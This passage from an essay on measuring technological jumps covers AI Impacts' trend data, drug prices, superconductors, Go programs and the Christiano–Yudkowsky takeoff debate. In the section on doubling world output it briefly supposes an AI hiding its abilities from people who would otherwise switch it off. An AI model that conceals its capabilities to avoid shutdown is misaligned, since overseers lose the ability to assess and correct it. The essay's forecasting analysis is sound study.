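|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 | $500 |
| Time lost, at $10 an hour | $1,500 (150 hours) | $600 (60 hours) |
| Risk that the drug kills the patient, at $1 million per death | $1,000 (1 in 1,000) | $10 (1 in 100,000) |
| Total | $2,700 | $1,110 |

The price has risen two and a half times, but the total has fallen by 59 per cent. If the total had been falling by 3 per cent a year, this fall would equal about 29 years of progress.

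To compute a jump, a researcher would need all these figures for earlier decades too. Old price lists sometimes survive, but hardly anyone recorded the hours patients spent travelling to clinics. Putting a value on the risk of death is also contentious. And the course of treatment keeps changing, so even a complete list of prices would not describe the same product over time.

### Adjusting medical prices for better results

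Health economists have tried to deal with these problems for more recent treatments. In *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1996), Cutler, McClellan and colleagues studied heart attacks, partly because each episode has a clear start and patients value survival. They used detailed bills from a teaching hospital from 1983 to 1994 and national records for elderly patients from 1984 to 1991.

The bills show how quickly a medical product changes. The economists could match the services behind 98 per cent of charges from one year to the next, but only 42 per cent over five years and 27 per cent over eleven. Some of the unmatched services were similar to earlier ones under a different name, but others were new. Balloon pumps that help the heart, for example, were not on the bills in 1987 but made up almost 1 per cent of the average bill by 1994.

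Cutler and colleagues first calculated what they call a service price index, which tracks the price of a set of medical services. The result depended on which prices they used and how often they updated the set:

| Service price index at the teaching hospital | Change per year, after general inflation |
|---|---|
| Official method, using list prices | +3.3% |
| Services an average patient received, never updated | +2.8% |
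| The same, updated every five years | +2.1% |
| The same, updated every year | +0.7% |

The differences between the last three rows come almost entirely from the cost of hospital rooms. The price of a room rose 60 per cent, but the average stay fell 36 per cent, so the cost of rooms per patient hardly changed (1.6 × 0.64 = 1.02). An index with a fixed length of stay includes the price increase but not the shorter stay.

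None of these indices counts the fact that more patients lived. Economists can often infer the value of better quality from what buyers are willing to pay, but insured patients pay little of the bill, so the price of a treatment isn't a good guide to its value. The economists therefore valued the extra months of life directly, in what they call a cost-of-living index:

index = 1 − (value of extra life − extra cost of treatment) / cost of the baseline years of life

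Between 1984 and 1991, life expectancy after a heart attack rose by eight months, to five years and ten months, while hospital spending in the first year rose by $3,600 per patient. The economists valued a year of life at $25,000 after subtracting ordinary living costs, and gave later years somewhat less weight. On that basis, the average patient was about $11,000 better off. The baseline years cost about $110,000, so the index fell by roughly a tenth, or 1.1 per cent a year.

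The result depends on the value assigned to a year of life. At $10,000, the net gain was only $2,000 and the index hardly changed. At $50,000, the net gain was $26,000 and the index fell by about 3 per cent a year. A researcher looking for a jump would therefore need to value life the same way before and after the new treatment.

It is also unclear how much of the longer survival came from treating heart attacks. Elderly people in general gained four months of life expectancy over the same period. When Cutler and colleagues counted only the improvement beyond that, the net gain fell from about $11,000 to $5,000. Their later *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (1999) estimated that the cost-of-living index was falling by 1 to 2 per cent a year while traditional indices were rising by about 3 per cent.

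The same method gives a rough figure for sulfapyridine. In the pneumonia trial, survival rose from 73 to 92 per cent. If each survivor lives for the same number of further years, and the net value of a year equals its living costs (as in the main heart-attack estimate), the index falls by 26 per cent (19/73), however many years that is. This ignores the price of the drug. If the index had been falling by 1 per cent a year, the drop would equal about 30 years of progress. The estimate applies only to patients who receive the drug, so an index for all pneumonia patients would fall gradually as coverage grew.

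### Speed of treatment and speed of adoption

Penicillin also shortened treatment for syphilis, but it is unclear by how much. Grace compares about 8 days of penicillin with more than 20 days for other treatments, which makes penicillin about two and a half times as fast. In a later study, AI Impacts reports that treatment with arsenic and bismuth took about a year, which makes penicillin more than 40 times as fast. The two figures for the older treatments may refer to different courses of treatment.

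The burden of a day's treatment also differed between the drugs. AI Impacts cites early penicillin courses of sixty or more injections in seven and a half days, which required a hospital stay. If a year of arsenic treatment meant 52 clinic visits of three hours each, it would have taken 156 hours. Eight full days in hospital is 192 hours, so the first penicillin patients might have lost more time despite finishing much sooner. Treatment outside hospital became practical only after 1945, when doctors began using penicillin in oil and beeswax, which needed fewer injections.

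The speed of adoption is a separate metric, and it largely determines how steeply mortality falls. Prontosil spread quickly, with sales growing at least fivefold each year, from 175,000 marks in 1935 to about 1 million in 1936 and more than 5 million in 1937, according to *Drugs That Changed Society*. But sales are only a rough guide to coverage, because they also depend on the price and on how much each patient takes. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* cites industry estimates that by 1950 American prescription sales were $250 million for antibiotics and $150 million for sulfa drugs, but we can't tell from these totals how many patients who needed the drugs went without them.

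Sales of a new drug start from zero, so a researcher can't compute a jump. They can instead compare how long different drugs took to go from, say, 10 to 90 per cent coverage, which is eight years in the invented example at the start of this section.

For an antibacterial much better than its predecessors, the metrics are likely to behave as follows:

| Metric | Likely pattern | Main difficulty | Example |
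|---|---|---|---|
| Cure rate among patients who finish treatment | Step, if the drug is more potent | Leaves out those who stop | Syphilis: about 90% before and after penicillin |
| Cure rate among all offered treatment | Step, if the drug is more potent or easier to take | Few records of who stopped | Syphilis: perhaps 22.5% to 90% |
| Case fatality in a trial | Step | Depends on which patients take part | Pneumonia: 27% to 8% |
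| Population mortality | Slope | Mixes the drug's effect with coverage and incidence | Syphilis: down 98%, never more than five years ahead |
| Inclusive cost per patient | Possibly a step | Hardly anyone recorded time lost or side effects | Syphilis: perhaps a few decades of progress |
| Quality-adjusted price | Step per treated patient, slope across all patients | Depends on the value of a year of life | Pneumonia: perhaps a 26% fall per treated patient |
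| Length of treatment | Step | A day in hospital differs from a clinic visit | Syphilis: more than 20 days, or about a year, to 8 days |
| Coverage | Rise from zero | No earlier trend | Prontosil: sales up at least fivefold a year |

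## Which kinds of metric show jumps, and whether discoveries show more

Across its 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Only 14 of them were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14. On average, just 1.4 per cent of the new records in a trend were large robust jumps, but those few records supplied about 14 per cent of the trend's total progress. AI Impacts also counted jumps of every size by kind of metric:

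| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

At face value, single properties of products, such as the size of a ship, jump far more often than measures of how well products do their main job. But the 73 jumps in product features are not all independent. Tall structures and Royal Navy warships account for at least half of them. Four overlapping records for tall structures each contain between five and eight jumps, and the warships' tonnage and displacement add 17 more. The Empire State Building alone appears four times, once in each height record.

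The other rows also depend heavily on a few cases. All five jumps in the last row come from one trend, the sparse record of book production. The row for performance proxies seems to leave out two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, that AI Impacts calculated were each more than a thousand years ahead of trend in pounds ginned per person per day. AI Impacts suspected that it was missing records of earlier gins. If the two gins were included, performance proxies would have one large jump for every three trends, about the same as technical features.

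Chance could also explain much of the difference between kinds of metric. Seventeen of the 24 product and technical features had at least one jump, compared with two of the six performance proxies. If both groups were equally prone to jumps, two or fewer proxies would have one about 11 per cent of the time. The contrast between product features (13 of 16) and everything else (7 of 22) is harder to attribute to chance, but the way AI Impacts chose its trends could still explain it. Grace points out that outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of trend. If people notice an exceptionally tall building more easily than a sudden fall in costs, the building trends they suggest will be more likely to contain jumps, even if costs jump just as often.

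Only three of the metrics were value proxies, which measure overall worth after costs. None showed a jump, but they were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers were more likely to miss one.

### The ten events behind the large robust jumps

If discoveries jump more than engineering improvements do, one might expect new physics to feature heavily among the ten events. It was the main source of two:

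| Event | Metric | Jump in years | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Very large project |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | Very large project |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New device passing a threshold |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New device passing a threshold |
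| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Very large project |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | New device passing a threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | Very large project |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 | New physics |
| First ICBM, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 | New device passing a threshold |
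| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New physics |

The last column sorts the events only roughly, and several could go in another category. The George Washington Bridge was a very large project across a busy stretch of water, but its designer also relied on an unconfirmed theory that longer decks need less stiffening. Its deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, when a ratio of 60 was normal. The second Atlantic cable was hardly a new device, since the first had worked eight years earlier. Nuclear weapons needed about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) as well as new physics.

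The Paris Gun may not have required much new technology. It carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, so Grace suggests that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the jump in altitude came mostly from a change in what the German army wanted.

We can't work out how often discoveries produce jumps from the two out of ten alone, because we would also need to know how many discoveries produced no jump. Grace glanced at a list of scientific advances and estimated that the twentieth century had about 70 of comparable importance, which would make the rate two out of 70, or about 3 per cent. But many of those advances gave nobody a new ability, at least at first, and AI Impacts never checked most of them against a metric. If only ten had affected something people were already measuring, the rate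 would be 20 per cent. Penicillin was also on the list, and AI Impacts found no jump from it.

The technical trends don't suggest that physics is unusually prone to jumps either. Particle accelerators, for example, had no jump of even ten years on any of the three measures AI Impacts tried. However, the comparison is biased against discoveries, since a capability with no earlier trend can't appear in the table.

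### A less selective sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whether or not anyone had kept figures on them. Sempere read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24 per cent, seemed to have big jumps. Sempere guessed that about a third of those twelve, or 8 per cent of the technologies, would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump. By comparison, 32 per cent of AI Impacts' trends passed it.

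Sempere's post is the closest thing to a replication of AI Impacts' work, and the two agree only loosely. An AI Impacts researcher commented on the post that the group had investigated eight of the same technologies. Sempere thought a big jump was plausible in seven of them, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three. Sempere judged whole technologies by eye, which is probably more generous than testing a particular metric. For example, Sempere counted printing as a big jump, but AI Impacts found no robust jump in either the price or the number of books.

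Sempere's sample doesn't clearly show more big jumps among discoveries than among engineering improvements. Printing, radar, aviation and aluminium production were all among the big jumps, and they look more like new devices and processes than new science.

Another commenter argued for separating jumps in technology from jumps in spending, because people can often tell in advance whether anyone is about to spend vastly more. That distinction may be more useful than discovery versus engineering for cases like the *Great Eastern*, where a builder mainly decided to make something much bigger. It would attribute the jump from nuclear weapons partly to technology and partly to spending.

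### Superconductors: a surprise in 1986, a jump in 1987

With superconductors, the big scientific surprise came a year before the big jump in temperature. The record temperature rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to 23.2 kelvin in 1974, or about 0.3 kelvin a year. In 1986, a ceramic surprised scientists by superconducting at 35 kelvin. That gain of 11.8 kelvin would have taken about 39 years at that rate but took 12, so the discovery was about 27 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a figure of 26 years.

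In 1987 a related ceramic, yttrium barium copper oxide, reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts included the 1986 result in the earlier trend, which raised the previous rate to 0.41 kelvin a year. The gain of 58 kelvin equals about 141 years of progress at that rate. It took one year, so the jump was 140 years.

If physicists had found the 1987 material first, the jump would have been about 220 years, because both the last value and the previous rate would have been lower. Finding a less impressive material a year earlier reduced the jump by more than a third. Grace guessed that the least impressive of these ceramics came first because there are many unimpressive ones, which become famous only if someone finds them before the better ones.

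The record temperature for superconductivity at ambient pressure reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there for 33 years. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, raised it to 151 kelvin by squeezing a mercury-based ceramic, cooling it to 4.2 kelvin and suddenly releasing the pressure. AI Impacts puts the rate of progress after the 1987 discovery at 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 18-kelvin gain would have taken about three years, so the new record was still about 30 years behind the trend.

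All these records are for ordinary pressure. Under enormous pressure, another material had already reached up to 260 kelvin in 2019, so a researcher who left pressure out of the metric wouldn't count 151 kelvin as a record.

### Smooth progress on what people try to improve

In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress tends to be smooth on whatever people are trying to improve, while other properties of a technology can change rapidly. That could explain the low count for performance proxies.

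Christiano made this argument in response to people who expect a sudden leap in AI because humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees after relatively little further evolution. He said evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology, so simple changes could make an enormous difference to those abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that keeps designing better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about sales all along would have made the obvious improvements earlier.

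Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, had already suggested two ways this might work. One is that people search hard for improvements in things they care about, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. The other is that people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile. Suppose a project is worth $100 and costs $110, and the cost falls by 5 per cent a year. After two years it costs just over $99, so somebody does it then and gains less than a dollar, rather than waiting for it to get cheaper. On this second account, a new technology could be suddenly very powerful only if it were also very expensive.

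Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they were vastly more powerful per kilogram but no cheaper per unit of energy. But Grace rejected the second explanation for them. Only a few years earlier, physicists generally hadn't thought such weapons possible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. The total cost of delivering an explosion, including aircraft and crews, may also have fallen abruptly, because one aircraft could now do the work of many, and aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried.

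Chess is better evidence for Christiano's theory. Programmers were directly trying to make their programs win, and the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Superconductors are evidence against it, because Deng and colleagues describe raising the temperature at which materials superconduct as the main driving force of research in the field, and that temperature jumped anyway. Christiano's defenders could correctly answer that physicists had mostly been searching among metals and alloys and had left ceramics almost untouched. But if they can always point to a neglected area after a jump, the theory isn't much use for predicting where jumps will occur.

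Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, objected more broadly in a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that an earlier version of an invention can contain nearly all of its technology and still have almost none of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but those prototypes didn't fly 80 per cent slower. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was almost able to do so an hour earlier, but that made little difference to anyone.

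These are good counterexamples if the metric is whether something works at all, but weaker ones if the metric is usefulness, which Christiano expects people to improve smoothly. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took another 16 years of work before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop. The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano, because it was useful as a weapon almost immediately.

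AI Impacts' counts slightly favour Christiano's view, but they are a poor test of it because people don't always neglect features. Shipping lines, for example, competed for decades to cross the Atlantic faster. A proper test would first rate how much effort had gone into each metric, then look for jumps. In 2020, Grace still listed the effect of effort as an open question.

### Poor first versions and obscure forerunners

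Korzekwa found several patterns in how major technologies arrive that affect whether a jump appears in the data. One is that the first version is almost always terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa explains that the easiest way to reach a milestone is to sacrifice everything else. For Alcock and Brown's bomber, for example, range mattered far more than the ability to carry bombs.

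A poor first version tends to hide a jump. Suppose an old method scores 100 and gains 1 point a year, while a new method starts at 20 and gains 10 points a year. The new method takes the record in the ninth year, by a single point:

| Year | Old method | New method | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 8 | 108 | 100 | 108 |
| 9 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 110 | 120 | 120 |

The biggest annual jump, in the tenth year, is about 8 years, so the invention never counts as even a moderate jump. But if some threshold keeps the same invention out of the record until year 20, it enters at 220 when the previous year's record was 119, which is a jump of 100 years.

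Korzekwa also noticed that lesser-known advances often come shortly before famous ones. The laser of 1960, for example, followed argon flashes in the 1940s and powerful electric lamps in the 1930s. Such forerunners make the famous jump smaller, as happened with superconductors, and a researcher who doesn't know about them will credit their progress to the famous invention. Whitney's gin was about 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but it would probably have looked far more impressive if AI Impacts hadn't known about the gins of 1747 and 1788.

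Progress also tends to speed up after a major advance. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser. Each year of laser progress therefore equaled about 20 years at the old rate, so every year would count as a new jump until the researcher updated the rate used for comparison.

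None of these patterns always holds. The first nuclear weapons worked well because scarce material and the urgency of the war forced the builders to solve the practical problems before testing anything. Computer hardware kept improving at a steady rate even when the underlying technology changed. Korzekwa had not tested the patterns statistically, and thought there was roughly a 50 per cent chance that at least one was mostly wrong.

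### Measuring the slope as well as the level

Jumps also tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of rate, and that in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. Of the other 23 trends, at most six had a jump. Grace cautioned that this was a quick observation and that the numbers might be slightly off.

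If the pattern is real, someone who sees a jump should expect a much higher chance of further fast progress. Most jumps may still not lead to faster progress, because many of the 14 trends also had other jumps. Part of the connection is arithmetic, since any sudden rise in the rate of progress puts the next record ahead of the old trend.

Measuring only the level can rank advances very differently from measuring the slope:

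| Advance | Jump in level | Rate before | Rate after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor of 1987 | 140 years | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 times |
| Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 19 years | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| First jet-propelled cars | Under 10 years on a single trend | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |

The superconductor ranks far ahead by level and the jet cars show almost no jump, but the jet cars rank first by slope. A researcher who wants to know how surprising a new record was should look at the level, but the slope probably matters more to someone trying to predict the next few records.

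The new rate of progress may not last, so it should be given with the dates it covers. After the pyramids grew from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. AI Impacts also lists pauses of 12, 24 and 27 years in the land speed record, the last beginning in 1970. The record temperature for superconductors at ordinary pressure rose by 58 kelvin between 1986 and 1987, then took until 2026 to rise by another 58.

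## Guarding against a metric chosen to fit the answer

Someone who already knows how a technology turned out can usually find a metric on which it progressed smoothly, and often one on which it jumped. Both sides of the dispute about AI can make the mistake of choosing a metric because it supports their view.

### Smooth in hindsight

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky predicts that however abruptly powerful AI arrives, somebody will be able to point to earlier systems that foreshadowed it. But a smooth curve found only afterwards doesn't show that people could have foreseen the event.

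Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. Someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal the year the AI's IQ goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. Researchers later find the right metric and see that the rate of progress never changed.

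The last year of this example contains no jump when measured against an exponential trend, but a jump of about 11 years against a linear one, because the AI had been gaining about 11 points a year and then gained 134. Neither calculation would have helped anyone at the time, because nobody had the IQ figures. To predict the transformation, people would also have needed to know that society changes at around 200.

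For the first intercontinental missile, people had both a record of rocket speeds and a calculation from physics of the speed needed to cross an ocean. Language models are more like Alexander's example. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Yudkowsky called this sort of argument a "shell game", because it uses a smooth trend in one thing as a reason to expect smoothness in another. People might be able to predict from the trend when a model will reach a certain perplexity, but not which perplexity would let it invent new weapons.

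Yudkowsky also suspected that some graph would make even nuclear weapons look like ordinary progress, perhaps one of destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry. AI Impacts' figures show no clear progress in the cost of explosive energy in 1945, which makes his suspicion plausible.

Christiano replied that gradualists don't need hindsight, and offered to predict gradual progress in AI's revenue, the jobs it does and its scores on any current benchmark. He asked Yudkowsky to propose something else if these were the wrong things to measure. This is a fair demand, because no measurement can count against a theory if its defenders reject every metric. But when Christiano asked whether one could measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

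The two returned to the subject in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021). Yudkowsky believed Steve Jobs had failed to find someone 90 per cent as good as himself to run Apple, and argued that gradualist reasoning would also have predicted that he could. Richard Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had looked hard for anyone besides Tim Cook, and noted that Apple's share price seemed healthy. Christiano said the prediction didn't follow, because he expects future technology to behave like past technology, which implies nothing about how much people differ in ability.

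Sempere's list of 50 technologies included the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits practical, as a possible big jump. One commenter objected that people probably care about how many computations they can buy per dollar, and that this metric's rate of progress hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. The metric is sensible for computing as a whole, but the commenter proposed it when the data were already available, so its smoothness is weaker evidence against a jump than if someone had named it in 1958.

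### Was AlphaGo a jump?

AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. No program before AlphaGo had beaten a professional without a handicap, so to most people it looked like a leap. Yudkowsky says it broke the trend in Go performance.

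Christiano tried to measure the leap in a later discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Go players describe a gap in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start. Another measure is the Elo rating, which is based on results: a player rated 200 points above another should score about 76 per cent against them. Christiano put earlier progress at about one stone or 200 Elo points a year, and compared DeepMind's programs with the best ones of 2012:

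| Program | Gain since 2012 | Years of progress in the gain | Years elapsed | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 4 to 5 stones | 4 to 5 | about 4 | 0 to 1 year |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 (Christiano calls it AlphaZero) | 3,200 Elo points | 16 | 5 | 11 years |

On these figures, the version that beat Fan Hui was barely ahead of schedule. It was already within one or two stones of the best humans, so it needed only a modest further gain to beat Lee Sedol. The bigger departure from schedule came afterwards, when DeepMind's programs became much stronger than human players.

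The 11-year figure is less certain than it looks. DeepMind counted one stone as 230 Elo points, and if programs had been gaining 230 points a year instead of 200, the jump would be about 9 years, just under AI Impacts' minimum. Christiano attributed at least two years of the lead to better hardware, and noted that testing programs against versions of themselves exaggerates differences in Elo. His own estimate rose from about 6 years to about 10 during the discussion. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects proposed by AI Impacts, which included checking Go for a jump in Elo, "adjusted for hardware". Go was not among the 38 trends AI Impacts eventually studied.

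Yudkowsky worried that someone had measured Go in stones because stones made AlphaGo look predictable, and called this a "hindsightful metric". Christiano answered that "stone" was just a name for a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's worry. Someone who trusted that graph would have expected programs to need another five to seven stones after 2012 to match the best humans, and to get there between 2017 and 2019, one to three years later than AlphaGo did.

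The graph may not have deserved that much trust. Yudkowsky doubted that the programs of 2012 were as strong as their ranks suggested. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, warning that the early data are poor. Programs seldom played in human tournaments, so they had no proper ratings until they began playing on an internet server.

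Another argument is that AlphaGo only looked like a jump from outside DeepMind, because the company improved it step by step and the public saw only a few results. Suppose a laboratory's program gains 50 Elo points a month for 18 months before the laboratory shows it to the public. The public sees a gain of 900 points. At the old rate of 200 points a year, that is 4.5 years of progress in 1.5 years, which puts the program 3 years ahead of the old trend. The laboratory's staff see the program pull ahead of that trend by only two months each month.

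So secrecy can make steady progress look like a jump. But the staff in this example would still see their program improving at 600 points a year, three times the old rate, and that change needs explaining too. Christiano's explanation for AlphaGo is that individual programmers had written most Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest. Someone judging how fast the technology can improve should use the laboratory's records, while someone judging how much warning everyone else will get should use the public ones.

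The time axis also matters. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* notes that AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. A graph of those three days could show a smooth climb, but the same climb would look like a vertical line on a graph marked in years.

Chess programs improved more steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump larger than a four-year one in 2008. That finding depends on which programs are in the record. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) discussed a similar straight line in chess ratings and reported that some readers had objected to the absence of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing program. Others said that a straight line in Elo ratings should count as exponential improvement in quality.

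### Finding a jump by trying enough metrics

A researcher who wants to find a jump can keep trying metrics until one appears. Of AI Impacts' 38 trends, 12 (32 per cent) had at least one large robust jump. If every metric had that chance and the metrics were independent, then for n metrics:

chance that at least one shows a jump = 1 − 0.68ⁿ

chance that at least one shows no jump = 1 − 0.32ⁿ

| Metrics tried | At least one with a large robust jump | At least one without |
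|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 2 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | 69% | 97% |
| 5 | 85% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

With five metrics to choose from, someone hoping for a jump would find one 85 per cent of the time, and someone hoping for a smooth trend would almost always find one. Jumps are even easier to find if they don't have to be robust. About 53 per cent of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, robust or not, and at that rate the chance of finding at least one such jump among five independent metrics would be 98 per cent.

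Real metrics are not independent, so the chance of finding a jump in at least one of five is lower than 85 per cent. The Pyramid of Djoser raised several height records at once, so checking a second height record after finding a jump in the first hardly counts as another try. If five metrics always moved together, trying all five would give the same 32 per cent chance of finding a jump as trying one. If they behaved like two independent metrics, the chance would be 54 per cent.

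The 32 per cent figure is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts picked trends likely to contain jumps. At Sempere's rougher guess of 8 per cent, five independent metrics would give a 34 per cent chance of at least one showing a jump.

The chance of finding a jump also depends on whether one searches a trend's whole history or looks only at a particular invention. The 32 per cent figure covers each trend's whole history, which can be centuries long. At the 1.4 per cent rate for individual new records, checking one randomly chosen record on each of five independent metrics would give about a 7 per cent chance of finding at least one jump. Researchers tend to examine famous inventions, though, for which the chance is probably higher.

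### Doubling world output

Christiano avoids these problems by naming in advance a metric that people already care about. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas world output now takes about 25 years to double.

The test requires only that very fast growth come before extremely fast growth, so growth can depart from its old trend. Suppose annual growth goes from 3 per cent to 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 96 per cent. Output more than doubles over the second to fifth years (1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48 = 2.2), before it has doubled in any single year, so Christiano is right. If growth goes from 3 per cent to 30 and then 300, output quadruples in a single year after rising by only about 42 per cent over the previous four, so Christiano is wrong.

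Checking whether world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one is a better test here than years of progress, because it bears directly on whether people will have time to prepare. Measured in years of progress, a doubling of world output in one year would be only 24 years ahead of the present trend, a smaller jump than the Washington Monument. If the four-year doubling comes first, governments and companies will probably see AI transforming the economy, and be able to study weaker systems, before the most powerful ones exist.

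Yudkowsky made a definite prediction of the opposite, which counts in the test's favor. But he also thinks output is the wrong thing to watch, partly because regulation can keep a capable technology out of the economy. A vaccine can take a day to design and years to get approved, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds little to output. Population mortality has a similar weakness as a measure of a new drug.

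Economic output may also be smooth for reasons unrelated to AI. It is the sum of a great many activities, and a breakthrough in one soon runs into bottlenecks in others. Yudkowsky therefore expects output to stay near its trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether. Alexander adds that an AI might hide its abilities from people who would otherwise switch it off. In either case, economists could report ordinary growth until a catastrophe.

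The test could also be falsely reassuring. Yudkowsky imagines someone using fairly crude AI to persuade voters to open their borders and allow more house-building, and these changes double world output in four years. Christiano's prediction would come true, but a much more dangerous AI could still arrive suddenly afterwards.

Christiano doubted that regulators everywhere would hold AI back, and named factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors as areas where it could raise output. But he conceded that progress would probably be abrupt if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

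The result may also come too late to be useful. Christiano suggested watching for a year in which world output grows by 10 per cent, but admitted that even this might be too late. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth that was a recovery from a pandemic. Such details are much easier to settle before anyone has seen the figures.

### Choosing in advance

For historical inventions it is too late to make a prediction, but a researcher can still limit the freedom to choose a convenient metric:

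1. Write down the decision that the answer is meant to inform. Someone planning for sudden military threats needs a different metric from someone investing in factories.
2. Fix the main metric, the start of the trend and its shape before looking at the invention's own value. AI Impacts usually chose its metrics while looking for data, which is practical but makes it hard not to see the answer. One person could collect the records and give a colleague only those from before the invention.
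3. Report several metrics, including at least one value proxy. If there are no data for the value proxy, say so.
4. Show the result under two plausible shapes of trend.
5. List every metric, source and trend that was tried, including the ones that were dropped, and explain why.

The *Great Eastern* shows why the first step matters. Suppose a harbour board in 1855 had to decide how large a dock to build, and had only past records to go on. The size of the largest ship would be a reasonable main metric. The board could use the Royal Navy's tonnage as a stand-in and fit both an exponential trend and a hyperbola:

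| | Exponential trend | Hyperbolic trend |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted record for 1858 | about 3,900 tons | about 4,200 tons |
| Size of the *Great Eastern* | 22,990 tons | 22,990 tons |
| Actual size divided by prediction | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Jump | 416 years | 11 years |

Measured in years, the ship was a large jump from one trend but not from the other. The choice of trend matters little to the harbour board, because a dock built for the ship that either trend predicted would have been far too small. The jumps are similar when measured by displacement, which the board should report as a second metric.

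A shipping company would need a value proxy, such as the cost of carrying a ton of cargo across the Atlantic. AI Impacts had no data on this cost over time, so the size of any jump in it is unknown. But the ship's commercial failure suggests that a company deciding whether to build its own giant ships should not have treated this one as a breakthrough.

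## Choosing a scale for AI capability

The harbour board could measure ships in tons. Tonnage is an interval scale, which means that equal differences in the number are equal differences in the thing measured, so a hundred extra tons is the same increase on a small ship as on a large one. AI researchers have no agreed unit of this kind for capability. Instead, they use accuracy on tests, an index that combines many tests, the length of task a model can finish, how well it predicts text, what a completed task costs, and how much AI speeds up research. A new model can be a sudden jump on one of these measures and an ordinary improvement on another.

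### Benchmark accuracy and emergent abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and accuracy is the share a model gets right. Accuracy is the easiest metric to understand, but equal gains in accuracy don't mean equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on their maths homework. Nobody would conclude that the first is 50 per cent better at maths. Accuracy also has a floor and a ceiling, so a model can improve a great deal while still scoring zero, and near 100 per cent its score must rise more slowly even if its ability keeps improving as fast as before.

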